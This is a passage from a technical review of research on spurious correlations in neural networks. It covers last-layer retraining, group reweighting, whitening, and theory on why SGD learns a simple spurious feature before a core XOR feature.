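The calculations above treat the network as the sum of a core part and a spurious part. Qiu and colleagues found such a division when they tracked the weights of individual neurons at ε = 0.1 in two tasks. One task had a spurious parity of degree four and a core parity of degree ten, and the other had a spurious staircase of degree seven and a core staircase of degree fourteen.

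Some neurons developed large weights on the spurious inputs early in training, and almost all of them stayed specialised in those inputs. The neurons that later specialised in the core inputs had not responded strongly to the spurious feature at the start. A four-layer network trained on staircases showed a similar division, with core neurons in one layer connecting mainly to core neurons in the layer below.

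This division would explain how last-layer retraining can work. If different neurons carry the two features, retraining can reduce the weights on the spurious neurons without losing the core feature. The table shows the average last-layer weight on core neurons divided by the average on spurious neurons.

| Last layer | Parity | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 1.58 | 1.79 |
| Refitted on the original skewed data | 3.56 | 2.13 |
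| Refitted on group-balanced data | 57 | 17 |

Refitting on balanced data reduced the average spurious weight to 0.01 in both tasks. Refitting on the original skewed data also shifted the balance towards the core neurons, but by much less.

The evidence from images is weaker. Qiu and colleagues fitted one last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious one, then counted the neurons with large weights in each. Because the two sets overlapped little, they suggested that image networks also contain separate subnetworks. But two small sets chosen at random from a ResNet-50's 2,048 representation neurons would also overlap little. The last column below gives the expected overlap for random sets of the same sizes, a figure the paper does not report.

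| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Neurons in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The observed overlaps are slightly larger than expected by chance. They show that a last layer can decode the two features from mostly different neurons, but they are not evidence that training separated the features.

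Even in the Boolean tasks, Qiu and colleagues observed that the core and spurious parts separate, and then assumed this separation in their persistence argument. The argument also assumes that the spurious part stays at its best margin throughout later training and that the core part contributes the same margin on every example. They acknowledge that proving the two parts remain separate would be particularly difficult. When they wrote, they knew of only one recent end-to-end analysis of how a network learns a parity, and it covered XOR without a spurious feature.

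One of their lemmas is meant to explain why spurious neurons do not turn into core neurons. According to the lemma, a spurious neuron's core weights receive no gradient if they add up to less than any one of its spurious weights. This condition is meant to ensure that the spurious inputs alone determine whether the neuron is on, but it does not. Four equal spurious weights cancel on 6 of the 16 possible combinations of spurious inputs, and the core weights can then determine whether the neuron is on. The lemma therefore needs a stronger condition, even if the observed separation is real.

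### When early mistakes do not identify the minority

Several methods for training without group labels rely on the network learning the spurious feature first. Just Train Twice (2021) trains a network briefly, then gives the examples it gets wrong extra weight in a second round of training. If the first network predicts from the spurious feature alone, its mistakes are exactly the minority examples.

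Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved that in their setting the network's early outputs can separate examples with spurious features from the rest. Their method, SPARE, uses those outputs to infer the groups. New methods still build on the idea that networks learn the spurious feature first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, using a linearised model, that networks learn the spurious feature faster early in training. Its argument concerns spurious features that are frequent and stronger than the core feature.

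Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when the spurious feature is not much easier to learn than the core one. They used the Jaccard score to measure how well the inferred minority group matched the true one. The score is the number of examples in both groups divided by the number in either. Suppose a dataset has 900 majority and 100 minority examples, and an early network misclassifies 90 of the majority and 70 of the minority. The inferred minority group is then these 160 misclassified examples. Of the 190 examples in either group, 70 are in both, so the score is 0.37. The method would give extra weight to 90 majority examples and 70 minority ones.

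Just Train Twice and SPARE identified the minority well in parity tasks and in other datasets with a much simpler spurious feature. On two harder datasets, their best Jaccard scores were below 0.5. One dataset had 60,000 examples, a spurious staircase of degree ten, a core staircase of degree fourteen and ε = 0.1. The other was a version of Dominoes in which the core half showed cats or dogs, the spurious half showed cars or trucks, and ε = 0.05. Retraining with extra copies of the inferred minority did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the images.

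The staircase result is partly due to the dataset's design. The first step of each staircase has a correlation of about 0.2 with the label, so the network can start learning both features at once and need not go through a stage where it depends on the spurious feature alone. In the parity task, by contrast, the spurious feature has a large advantage from the start.

The next table compares ERM with last-layer retraining on the two harder datasets. Qiu and colleagues report core correlations, converted here to accuracy on balanced data.

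| Training | Staircases | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network on data with no spurious correlation | 88% | 85% |
| ERM on the skewed data | 78% | 69% |
| ERM, then a new last layer fitted to balanced data | 81% | 78% |

The debiasing methods compared did worse than plain ERM on both datasets. Last-layer retraining helped, but it recovered only about 30% of the accuracy lost on the staircases and a little over half on Dominoes. This partial recovery is evidence against the claim that the spurious feature barely reduces the core feature's decodability. When data are limited and the two features are similarly complex, the correlation can make the core feature harder to decode as well as causing the network to underuse it.

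### How more data can change the preferred feature

These results depend on both training time and the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, focus on the data. They compare a trained network with an ideal learner that looks for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the predictor itself and the information needed to correct its uncertainty about each label. Its total length is

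L + N·r,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N is the number of examples and r is the average number of bits per label that remain once the predictor is known.

A spurious predictor has a small L but leaves some uncertainty about every label. A core predictor has a larger L but a smaller r. The ideal learner switches to the core predictor when

N > (L_core − L_spurious)/(r_spurious − r_core).

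For example, suppose the core predictor takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the spurious one and predicts every label perfectly. If the spurious predictor is right 95% of the time, it leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, so the switch comes at about 3,500 examples, roughly 175 of them minority examples. If it is right 99% of the time (ε = 0.01), it leaves only 0.08 bits, and the switch comes at about 12,400 examples, roughly 124 of them minority examples. In this example, the number of minority examples changes much less than the size of the whole dataset.

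To measure L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large datasets in which only one feature predicted the label, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the network reached its final performance. By this measure, a predictor is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. Qiu and colleagues instead define simplicity by the computation needed.

Marty and colleagues tested this on a task of classifying handwritten digits as low or high, with colour as the spurious feature. In the main example, colour indicated the correct label 75% of the time (ε = 0.25). They trained a network with two hidden layers on different amounts of data, then shuffled each feature at test time to measure how much accuracy depended on it. The network relied mainly on colour when trained on few examples and mainly on the digit when trained on more. Across this and related tasks, the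 predicted and observed points at which the network switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

The two sides of that comparison aren't fully independent, because both come from training the same kind of network on the same features. Their agreement shows that the network's behaviour with competing features can be predicted from how it learns each one alone, but it doesn't explain why some features take more examples to learn. Using the method on photographs would require datasets that isolate each feature, which are hard to make when nobody knows what the spurious feature is.

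The ideal learner switches abruptly because each candidate predictor uses only one type of feature. In the experiments, networks changed gradually and could use both features near the switching point. This fits the persistence calculation better, since the best solution there keeps some weight on the spurious feature. The experiments measured which features the networks used, so they do not show how much of the digit was decodable while colour still dominated.

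In a second task, Marty and colleagues found that more data can make networks rely less on a useful feature. They made the digit's label wrong 15% of the time and balanced the colours so that colour alone was useless. They also added a column of pixels to each image, with one of 100 arbitrary patterns. The pattern revealed how colour related to the label in that example, so a network that memorised all the patterns could predict the label better than one that used the digit. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate amounts of data, then fell as networks learned the patterns. The digit is not quite a core feature here, since it doesn't always determine the label, but the result shows that a preference for simple features can sometimes keep networks using a useful feature instead of a more complex spurious one.

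### When training time limits the benefit of data

Marty and colleagues trained each network until its performance stopped improving, but in practice training often stops sooner. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) studied how a fixed training budget affects a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a stack of fully connected layers, and a transformer, the design used in modern language models.

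Paren used a noisy version of parity. Each feature consists of d bits, half of which form the hidden parity and half of which are irrelevant, so the network must learn which bits matter. A larger d makes the feature harder to learn. Flipping one relevant bit in a chosen fraction of examples makes the feature indicate the wrong label in those examples.

The table shows the transformer's test accuracy on a single noiseless feature with d = 18. The fixed budget was 10,000 training steps, while the scaled budget grew in proportion to the number of examples.

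| Training examples | Fixed budget | Scaled budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.1% | 100.0% |

With 80,000 examples and a fixed budget, the transformer did no better than guessing. Its training accuracy was only 50.6%, so the problem was slow learning rather than memorisation. With the scaled budget, it reached perfect accuracy using the same amount of data. The two budgets are identical at 8,000 examples, so the difference of about five points in that row roughly indicates how much results vary between runs.

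Paren also trained both types of network on two competing features. One had eight bits and was right 85% of the time, while the other varied in size and reliability. With at least 80,000 examples and a scaled budget for the transformer, both types learned to use the better feature in every combination tested. This supports Marty and colleagues' general prediction that enough data can overcome a preference for a simpler feature, given long enough training.

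A harder experiment combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one strong feature that was always right. The weak features were independent, so a majority vote among them would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both types of network fitted nearly all the training data but struggled to use the strong feature once it had ten or more bits. When the weak features had only two bits each, this problem began only when the strong feature had fourteen bits.

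The simplest weak features did the least harm in this experiment, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that simpler spurious features caused longer delays. Memorisation may explain the difference. Longer weak features add more random bits to each example, which makes examples easier to tell apart and memorise. Qiu and colleagues measured the delays on a continuous supply of new examples, where memorisation doesn't help.

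When Paren also switched to a continuous supply, the MLP improved in all settings, but the transformer often got worse even with 100,000 training steps. In the experiments on single noisy features, the transformer did better with wrong labels and the MLP did better with complex features. Paren attributes this contrast to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. However, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and used a different learning rate and regularisation, so architecture alone may not explain the contrast.

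## 2023–2026: Tests of what last-layer retraining relies on

On artificial tasks, researchers build the core feature themselves and can check a network's representation against it. On photographs and text, the main evidence for the feature-learning assumption is that last-layer retraining works. If a new last layer reaches 92% worst-group accuracy, a linear classifier can decode the core feature from the frozen representation with at least that accuracy. The gain over ERM measures how badly the old last layer used the representation. A new layer can gain many points just by no longer favouring the larger class, which has little to do with the spurious feature.

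### Retraining without group labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested whether last-layer retraining needs group-balanced data. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text, and fitted each new last layer to half of the validation set. Their class-balanced version samples each class equally often and ignores the groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The ERM networks in the table also used class-balanced sampling, and their training data included the held-out data.

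| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New last layer, class-balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| New last layer, group-balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The class-balanced version matches DFR on Waterbirds and nearly matches it on CivilComments. The group sizes suggest that this is due to the weight the smallest group receives in the final fit, rather than to a core feature so prominent in the representation that even skewed data reveal it. The next table shows the smallest group's share of the weight, calculated from the group sizes that LaBonte and colleagues list.

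| Dataset | No balancing | Class-balanced | Group-balanced | Class-balanced accuracy minus DFR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% | +0.2 |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25.0% | −13.3 |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 18.7% | 25.0% | −1.4 |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% | −6.1 |

Class balancing performs nearly as well as DFR on the two datasets where it also nearly balances the groups. In the Waterbirds validation set, each bird type is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. In MultiNLI, the classes are already balanced, so class balancing changes nothing.

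In another experiment, which is more informative about the representation, LaBonte and colleagues started from a group-balanced set and replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 faces from each group, and cutting the worst group to a quarter left 23 blond men and 161 blond women. On average over the four datasets, retraining with a quarter of the worst-group data achieved 67% of the full gain over ERM. Some of that gain comes from keeping the classes equal in size, but the result still suggests that a last layer can learn a good deal from a few dozen minority examples, at least on top of a pretrained network.

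LaBonte and colleagues also split the training set at random, trained the network on 95% of it with class balancing, and fitted a class-balanced last layer to the other 5%. On Waterbirds, that 5% is about 240 images, only about 12 of them from the minority groups. Compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data, the split raised worst-group accuracy on every dataset except MultiNLI, by up to 17%. They called this a "free lunch" but didn't explain it. The reason isn't obvious, since both parts of the split have the same skew.

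### Weighting mistakes instead of groups

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) goes further towards balanced groups without labelling them. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network by ERM on 80% of the training set until it fits nearly every example, then refit the last layer on the other 20%. (This is a different Qiu from the first author of *Complexity Matters*.) Each of those examples gets a weight proportional to

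exp(−γ·p)/n_y,

where p is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct class, n_y is the number of examples in that class and γ is a constant that the user chooses. At γ = 4.4, an image that the network gets completely wrong counts e^4.4, or about 81, times as much as an image of the same class that it gets right with certainty. A further penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

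The network is worse on new minority images than on new majority images, so minority images get larger weights. On Waterbirds at γ = 4.4, the four groups carried 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, though their shares of the images ranged from 1.2% to 73%. Just Train Twice, by contrast, needs a network that has not yet fitted its training data. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues reported the best results to date on Waterbirds and MultiNLI among methods that train without group labels, but they used group labels to choose γ and the penalty strength.

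AFR can only work if the representation already contains the core feature, an assumption taken from Kirichenko and colleagues. AFR's success supports this assumption as much as DFR's does. The 20% of the data used to retrain the last layer includes only about 11 waterbirds on land, so the bird must be fairly easy to find in the representation. But the network was pretrained on ImageNet, as in the earlier Waterbirds experiments.

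SELF, a method from LaBonte and colleagues, fine-tunes the last layer on the held-out examples where the trained network disagrees most with a copy from earlier in training. With as few as 20 labelled examples, it reached worst-group accuracies of 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI. Random examples worked nearly as well on Waterbirds and slightly better on CivilComments, but reached only 65.0% on MultiNLI.

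When LaBonte and colleagues instead chose the examples that the network got most wrong, the fine-tuned layer usually failed to fit even those examples. On MultiNLI it got none of them right. They took this as evidence that such examples are too hard to learn without changing the features. But this is weak evidence that the core feature is missing, because mislabelled or ambiguous sentences would give the same result, and worst-group accuracy on new examples still rose to 72.2%.

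### The neural-collapse hypothesis

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tried to explain the "free lunch" in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). Their first hypothesis involved neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean. Earlier work had found that this happens on training data but not on new data.

If a network collapsed in this way on Waterbirds, the mean for waterbirds would lie close to the waterbirds on water, because they make up 95% of the class. A last layer fitted to the collapsed points would therefore be biased towards the background. Held-out images would not have collapsed, so a new last layer fitted to them could still learn how bird and background vary separately. Long training by gradient descent would then move that layer towards the max-margin solution, which under some conditions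 has the best possible worst-group accuracy.

To test for collapse, Hill and colleagues compared the spread within classes with the distance between them. With two classes, their measure equals

v/(2d²),

where v is the variance of the representations around their class means, along the line through the two means, and d is half the distance between the means. If v = 1 and d = 5, the measure is 0.02, and complete collapse makes it zero. On all four benchmarks it fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

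This test may have missed collapse in the last layer's inputs. For ResNet-50, Hill and colleagues measured vectors with 100,352 entries, which is 2,048 × 49. These were apparently the network's feature maps at 49 positions in the image, but the last layer receives only the 2,048 averages over those positions. The averages can collapse even if the maps still vary.

The tests also gave little support to the max-margin part of the hypothesis. If it were right, groups whose held-out examples had larger minimum margins should have had higher test accuracy. The correlation between minimum margin and accuracy was about 0.28 on Waterbirds, around 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments. The retrained last layer was also still some way from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, so reaching that solution can hardly explain its accuracy.

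### Group balance as the explanation

Hill and colleagues then varied the minority share ε from about 0.05 to 0.5, separately for the network's training data and the last layer's data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly helped only when the last layer's data had a larger ε than the network's training data, and it did harm when they had a smaller one. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was close to that of a whole network trained at the last layer's ε, especially on CivilComments. Across the settings, the correlation between the accuracies of ERM and retraining averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.8 on MultiNLI and about 0.74 on CelebA.

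On the ordinary benchmarks, with no class balancing and the same ε in both stages, a new last layer never did clearly better than ERM. Hill and colleagues attribute much of the free lunch to a poor baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes during ERM by drawing examples of the smaller class more often. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* had since shown that, with this sampling, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments can collapse during training and end no better than without class balancing. The likely reason is overfitting. On CelebA, each blond face is drawn 5.7 times as often as each non-blond face, so the network sees the same 1,387 blond men again and again.

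Hill and colleagues attribute the gain on Waterbirds to the validation set, whose groups are much better balanced than the training set's. This explains the 92.6% in the table above, but it does not obviously explain gains from a 95-to-5 split of the training set alone, so a small part of the effect may remain unexplained. A few combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments also beat every version of ERM by more than a standard deviation.

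Hill and colleagues fitted a class-balanced last layer to a network whose worst-group accuracy had collapsed on CelebA. This brought accuracy back to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced ERM network, so the collapse had mostly affected the last layer and the core feature was still decodable. The result is better evidence for the feature-learning assumption than the free lunch, because it separates damage to the last layer from damage to the representation.

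The group-balance explanation also assumes that the representation already contains the core features, since better-balanced data can't add a feature that the representation lacks. Balancing only the last layer's data works about as well as balancing all the training data, which suggests that the skew did little harm to these representations. Hill and colleagues list how ERM learns both core and spurious features as an open question.

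### Minority representations are more spread out

A representation can contain the core feature for every group and still work less well for some groups than for others. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* compared groups within each class using their covariance matrices, which describe how each group's representations vary. The minority groups' matrices had the larger spectral norm, meaning that these groups had more variance in the direction where each varied most.

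Extra variance can cause errors even when the average is right. If two groups have normally distributed margins with a mean of 2, the group with standard deviation 1 has an error rate of about 2%, and the group with standard deviation 2 has an error rate of about 16%. Shifting the threshold to reduce the second group's errors would increase another group's errors. However, the classifier may not use the direction in which a group varies most, and the paper presents the imbalance only as a potential source of the disparities.

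### A medical dataset where the repair is partial

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on ISIC Skin, a set of skin lesion photographs that the classifier must label as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant image does. Le and colleagues pasted patches into 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images to create the missing group. They then fitted the last layer of a pretrained and fine-tuned ResNet-50 to 60 images from each group.

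| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the group that was worst under ERM rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. Benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose to 77.7%.

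In the rows without patches, the new layer raised accuracy, averaged over the two classes, from 79.3% to 81.8%. Most of the change came from classifying more malignant images correctly and fewer benign ones, as one would expect from correcting a bias towards the larger class. The training set has more than seven benign images for every malignant one.

The results for patched malignant images are also questionable. Under ERM, adding a patch to a malignant lesion made almost no difference, so the network does not seem to have treated a pasted patch as a sign of a benign lesion. After DFR, malignant lesions were easier to classify with a patch than without one. The new last layer may have learned to detect the pasting, since every patched malignant image in the data had been edited.

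Le and colleagues found that DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on ISIC Skin and 65% on Waterbirds, and they interpreted this as the removal of many irrelevant features. On ISIC Skin, the fitting method alone could explain most of the zeros. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty ordinarily keeps no more nonzero weights than it has examples, so with 240 images and 2,048 weights, at least 88% of the weights would be zero regardless of the features.

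Their activation maps, which show the parts of an image that a neuron responds to, are more informative. Some neurons responded to the lesion, others to the patch, and others to the lesion only when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. DFR kept some of these switching neurons. The features were therefore less cleanly separated than in the parity experiments, where separate subnetworks appeared. A linear layer can sometimes separate features that a neuron mixes. If one neuron computes b + s and another computes s, subtracting the second from the first gives b. But a switching neuron doesn't respond to the lesion in images with a patch, so subtraction can't recover the lesion signal there and other neurons have to supply it.

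Le and colleagues offer two possible explanations: logistic regression may be poor at picking out the pure core neurons, or ERM may not have learned the core feature well enough. Their data don't show which is correct. They also warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that one dataset is not enough to support a general conclusion.

### Whitening the representation

If logistic regression is the weak point, changing only the fit should help. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) tested this by whitening the representation before fitting. Whitening rotates and rescales the numbers in the representation so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance one. It needs no group labels and adds no information.

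Whitening matters because of the penalty on squared weights. Suppose the background varies along a direction with variance 100 and the bird along a direction with variance 1. To produce scores with the same spread, the classifier needs a weight of 0.1 on the background or 1 on the bird, so the penalty for using the bird is 100 times as large. Whitening makes the penalties equal by giving every direction the same variance. Rescaling each coordinate separately, as DFR does, is not enough. If 100 rescaled coordinates all carried the background and one carried the bird, the background would still have a direction with variance 100.

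Holstege and colleagues showed that the max-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the sum of squared margins while keeping each margin at least 1. It therefore avoids the large margins that the background produces on majority examples, an effect similar to the equal margins of Puli and colleagues. For a linear model on centred data, whitening with an ordinary weight penalty is also equivalent to a version of the score penalty from *Gradient Starvation*.

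Holstege and colleagues fitted class-balanced logistic regressions to the training representations of fine-tuned networks. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over rescaling each coordinate. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Each comparison used the same network, images and class weights, so the 13.5-point gain came entirely from better use of the same representation.

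With DFR and AFR, whitening improved worst-group accuracy only on Waterbirds. Holstege and colleagues used a validation set with the same skew as the training set, containing 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced fit for DFR had 52 images, compared with 532 in the usual split. Whitening may add less when more balanced images are available.

Their theorem shows what whitening cannot do. In their synthetic model, the core and spurious features are each ±1 plus noise of variance σ², and the spurious one is multiplied by an arbitrary scale. There are more irrelevant coordinates than examples, and both numbers grow in proportion. It follows from the theorem that, after whitening, the spurious feature's contribution to the score divided by the core feature's tends to

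ρσ²/(1 + σ² − ρ²), where ρ = 1 − 2ε.

The ratio no longer depends on scale, so a spurious feature has no advantage from being large. At ε = 0.1, the ratio is about 0.02 when σ = 0.1 and about 0.59 when σ = 1. When the core feature is noisy, using the spurious one still helps the classifier, as in the analysis of two noisy predictors by Ye and colleagues. Whitening also relies on the assumption that high-variance features tend to be spurious. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may be an exception, which would explain the result on MultiNLI.

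### Sorting the results

The experiments support claims of different strength about the representation.

| Result | Best reading |
|---|---|
| Over 92% on Waterbirds and over 80% on CivilComments with balanced or nearly balanced data | The core feature is encoded |
| Recovery of a collapsed CelebA network by a new last layer | The core feature is encoded, and the old last layer was at fault |
| Gain of 13.5 points from whitening on Waterbirds | The last layer was badly weighted |
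| Gain on skin lesions without patches | Mostly a correction for unequal classes |
| Whitening helps DFR with 52 balanced Waterbirds images | The core feature is encoded, but too weakly for an ordinary fit to so small a set |
| ERM beats class-balanced retraining on MultiNLI | Unclear: weak encoding or too little data |

Weak encoding has the least evidence. Testing it would require enlarging the balanced set further and checking whether accuracy reaches that of a network trained without the spurious correlation. If accuracy levelled off below that, the representation would be limiting it. On ISIC Skin, where a balanced set of 240 images gave 81.8% accuracy on ordinary lesions, either outcome is possible.

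Nearly all of these networks also started from pretrained weights, so the results are only weak evidence that ERM put the core feature there.

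## 2026: A proof that SGD learns the simple spurious feature first

LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a two-layer network trained on data whose core feature is XOR and whose spurious feature is a single input, with both layers trained together by SGD on the logistic loss. They describe their theorem as the first to cover such a network's training from random starting weights to test accuracy on each group. Earlier theorems assumed a core feature that was already a direction in the input, layers trained one at a time, or a linear approximation of the network. They prove that if the minority share is small enough, the network relies on the spurious feature rather than the core one, and so gets nearly every majority example right and nearly every minority example wrong.

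### How SGD learns XOR on its own

The proof builds on an analysis of the same network trained on data without a spurious feature. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) considers inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, with the label y = −x₁x₂. The label is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they agree. The network has to learn which two of the d inputs determine the label.

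The network has p neurons and computes the score

f(x) = (1/p)·Σ a_j·max(0, w_j·x),

where neuron j has a list w_j of d input weights and one output weight a_j. At the start, w_j points in a random direction and has a small length θ, and a_j is +θ or −θ. Every SGD step uses a batch of new examples.

Glasgow proved that the loss tends to zero as d grows, after about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. Training uses d times a power of log d examples in total. A nearly linear network, whose features hardly change during training, needs about d² examples for the same task.

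Most examples have no net effect on the two weights that matter. Two examples that differ only in the signs of both x₁ and x₂ have the same label. If the neuron is on for both, they push its first two weights equally hard in opposite directions, and if it is off for both, neither pushes them. The pair has an effect only if the neuron is on for just one of them. At the start, this happens for only about one pair in √d, because x₁ and x₂ contribute very little to the neuron's weighted sum.

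The chance rises in proportion to the weights on x₁ and x₂, so these weights grow exponentially. In Glasgow's formula, the rate is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4 per unit of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by η. The useful part of these weights starts about √d times smaller than the whole weight vector, so growing to that size takes about (½·log d)/0.4 = 1.25·log d time units, or about 5.8 at d = 100. This estimate is rough because the formula holds only while these weights are small.

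In the second stage of the proof, neurons that have learned x₁ and x₂ outgrow the others because their input and output weights speed up each other's growth. Glasgow notes that the argument would fail if only the first layer were trained, because the other neurons might then grow just as fast.

### One extra input

LaBonte and Muthukumar changed only the third input, x₃, in Glasgow's problem. It now equals the label with probability 1 − ε and has the opposite sign with probability ε (λ in their notation). When ε = ½, the two problems are the same.

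The proof tracks training by splitting each neuron's input weights into four parts. A neuron with a positive output weight a raises the score, so it should respond when x₁ and x₂ differ, while a neuron with a negative a should respond when they agree. The names of the first two parts therefore depend on the sign of a.

| Part of w | If a > 0 | If a < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Part along (1, −1) | Part along (1, 1) |
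| Opposing | Part along (1, 1) | Part along (1, −1) |
| Spurious | w₃ | w₃ |
| Remaining | w₄ to w_d | w₄ to w_d |

For example, suppose a neuron's first two weights are 0.5 and −0.3 and its output weight is positive. The core part is (0.4, −0.4) and the opposing part is (0.1, 0.1). If the output weight were negative, (0.1, 0.1) would be the core part and (0.4, −0.4) the opposing part. Below, "core weight" means the length of the core part.

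A network that had learned just XOR would have only core parts. Four neurons, two for each label, are enough to compute ½·(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|), which equals the label.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem describes what happens as d grows. Write A ≪ B when A/B tends to zero. For some large constant C, the conditions are:

- log(d)/d^C ≪ η ≪ 1/log³ d for the learning rate,
- log⁵ d ≪ p ≪ d^C for the number of neurons,
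- d^(−C/2) ≪ θ ≪ 1/log^(5C) d for the size of the starting weights,
- m ≫ d·log⁶(d)/θ² for the batch size,
- ε ≪ 1/log d for the minority share.

After T training steps, the network then has an accuracy of at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C). T is of order log(d)/(η·log log d) if θ is one over a power of log d, and of order log(d)/η if θ is one over a power of d.

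The condition on ε describes a sequence of increasingly large problems in which the minority share falls to zero, so it doesn't give a threshold for any single dataset. For a sense of scale, 1/log d is 0.22 at d = 100 and 0.07 at d = 1,000,000.

The failure occurs even when minority examples are plentiful. A minority share of 1/log² d satisfies the condition, and every batch then contains far more than d minority examples. The network never sees the same batch twice, so memorisation doesn't explain the failure. This result therefore differs from the memorisation accounts of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues and of Puli and colleagues.

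LaBonte and Muthukumar say that the spurious feature dominates even with enough training data to learn XOR alone. In the first case, where θ is one over a power of log d, the theorem covers enough examples for this, but probably too few steps for a network to learn XOR even without the spurious feature. Without that feature, the core weight still needs about 1.25·log d time units to catch up, and the theorem covers only about log(d)/log log d, which is shorter once d is large enough.

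The second case allows a fairer comparison. There, the spurious weight has to grow from about θ to about 1 at a rate of about ½, which takes 2·log(1/θ) time units. If θ is below about d^(−0.63), this is longer than 1.25·log d. A network without the spurious feature should by then be classifying correctly, since the sign of its score depends on the core weight's size relative to the others. This is again a rough calculation, and Glasgow's theorem does not cover starting weights that small. For such small θ, the batch must contain more than d² examples, so the network fails to learn XOR from far more data than XOR alone requires.

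The theorem also covers training only up to T. LaBonte and Muthukumar write that the spurious feature "inevitably" dominates, but their proof doesn't show whether it still does after T.

### The signs line up

Early in training the scores are close to zero, so every example has nearly the same gradient weight. This lets LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate the average push on each part of a neuron. For the spurious weight, the change per step is approximately

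η·a·(½ − ε).

The neuron is on for about half of the examples, and among those x₃ agrees with the label more often than it disagrees, by a margin of 1 − 2ε. There is no cancellation between pairs here, because x₃ predicts the label by itself.

The push does not depend on the spurious weight, and it has the same sign as the neuron's output weight. About half of the neurons start with a spurious weight of the opposite sign. The push quickly carries these weights through zero, because a typical spurious weight starts with size only θ/√d, while the output weight has size θ. At d = 100 and ε = 0.1, a typical neuron needs about 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 time units, or five steps at a learning rate of 0.05. In the proof, this phase lasts about √(log(d)/d)/η steps, which is long enough for the slowest neuron too.

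From then on, neurons that raise the score respond more when x₃ = +1, and neurons that lower it respond more when x₃ = −1, so every neuron helps predict the label from x₃.

### The spurious weight gets a head start

A neuron's output weight grows with its spurious weight, which makes the next push on the spurious weight stronger. Up to constant factors, the changes per step are now

- η·(|w₃| + θ) for the spurious weight,
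- at most η·(core weight) + η·θ·log^C(d)/√d for the core weight.

Both weights grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses the core weight yet. The second term is smaller for the core weight by a factor of √d, apart from powers of log d. The spurious weight's larger second term gives it a large lead from the beginning, and the lead persists because the two weights have similar exponential growth.

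After about log log(d)/η steps, the spurious weight has reached θ times a power of log d, while the core weight is still within a power of log d of its starting value. The network now predicts from x₃ alone on nearly all inputs. This part of the proof also works when ε is constant.

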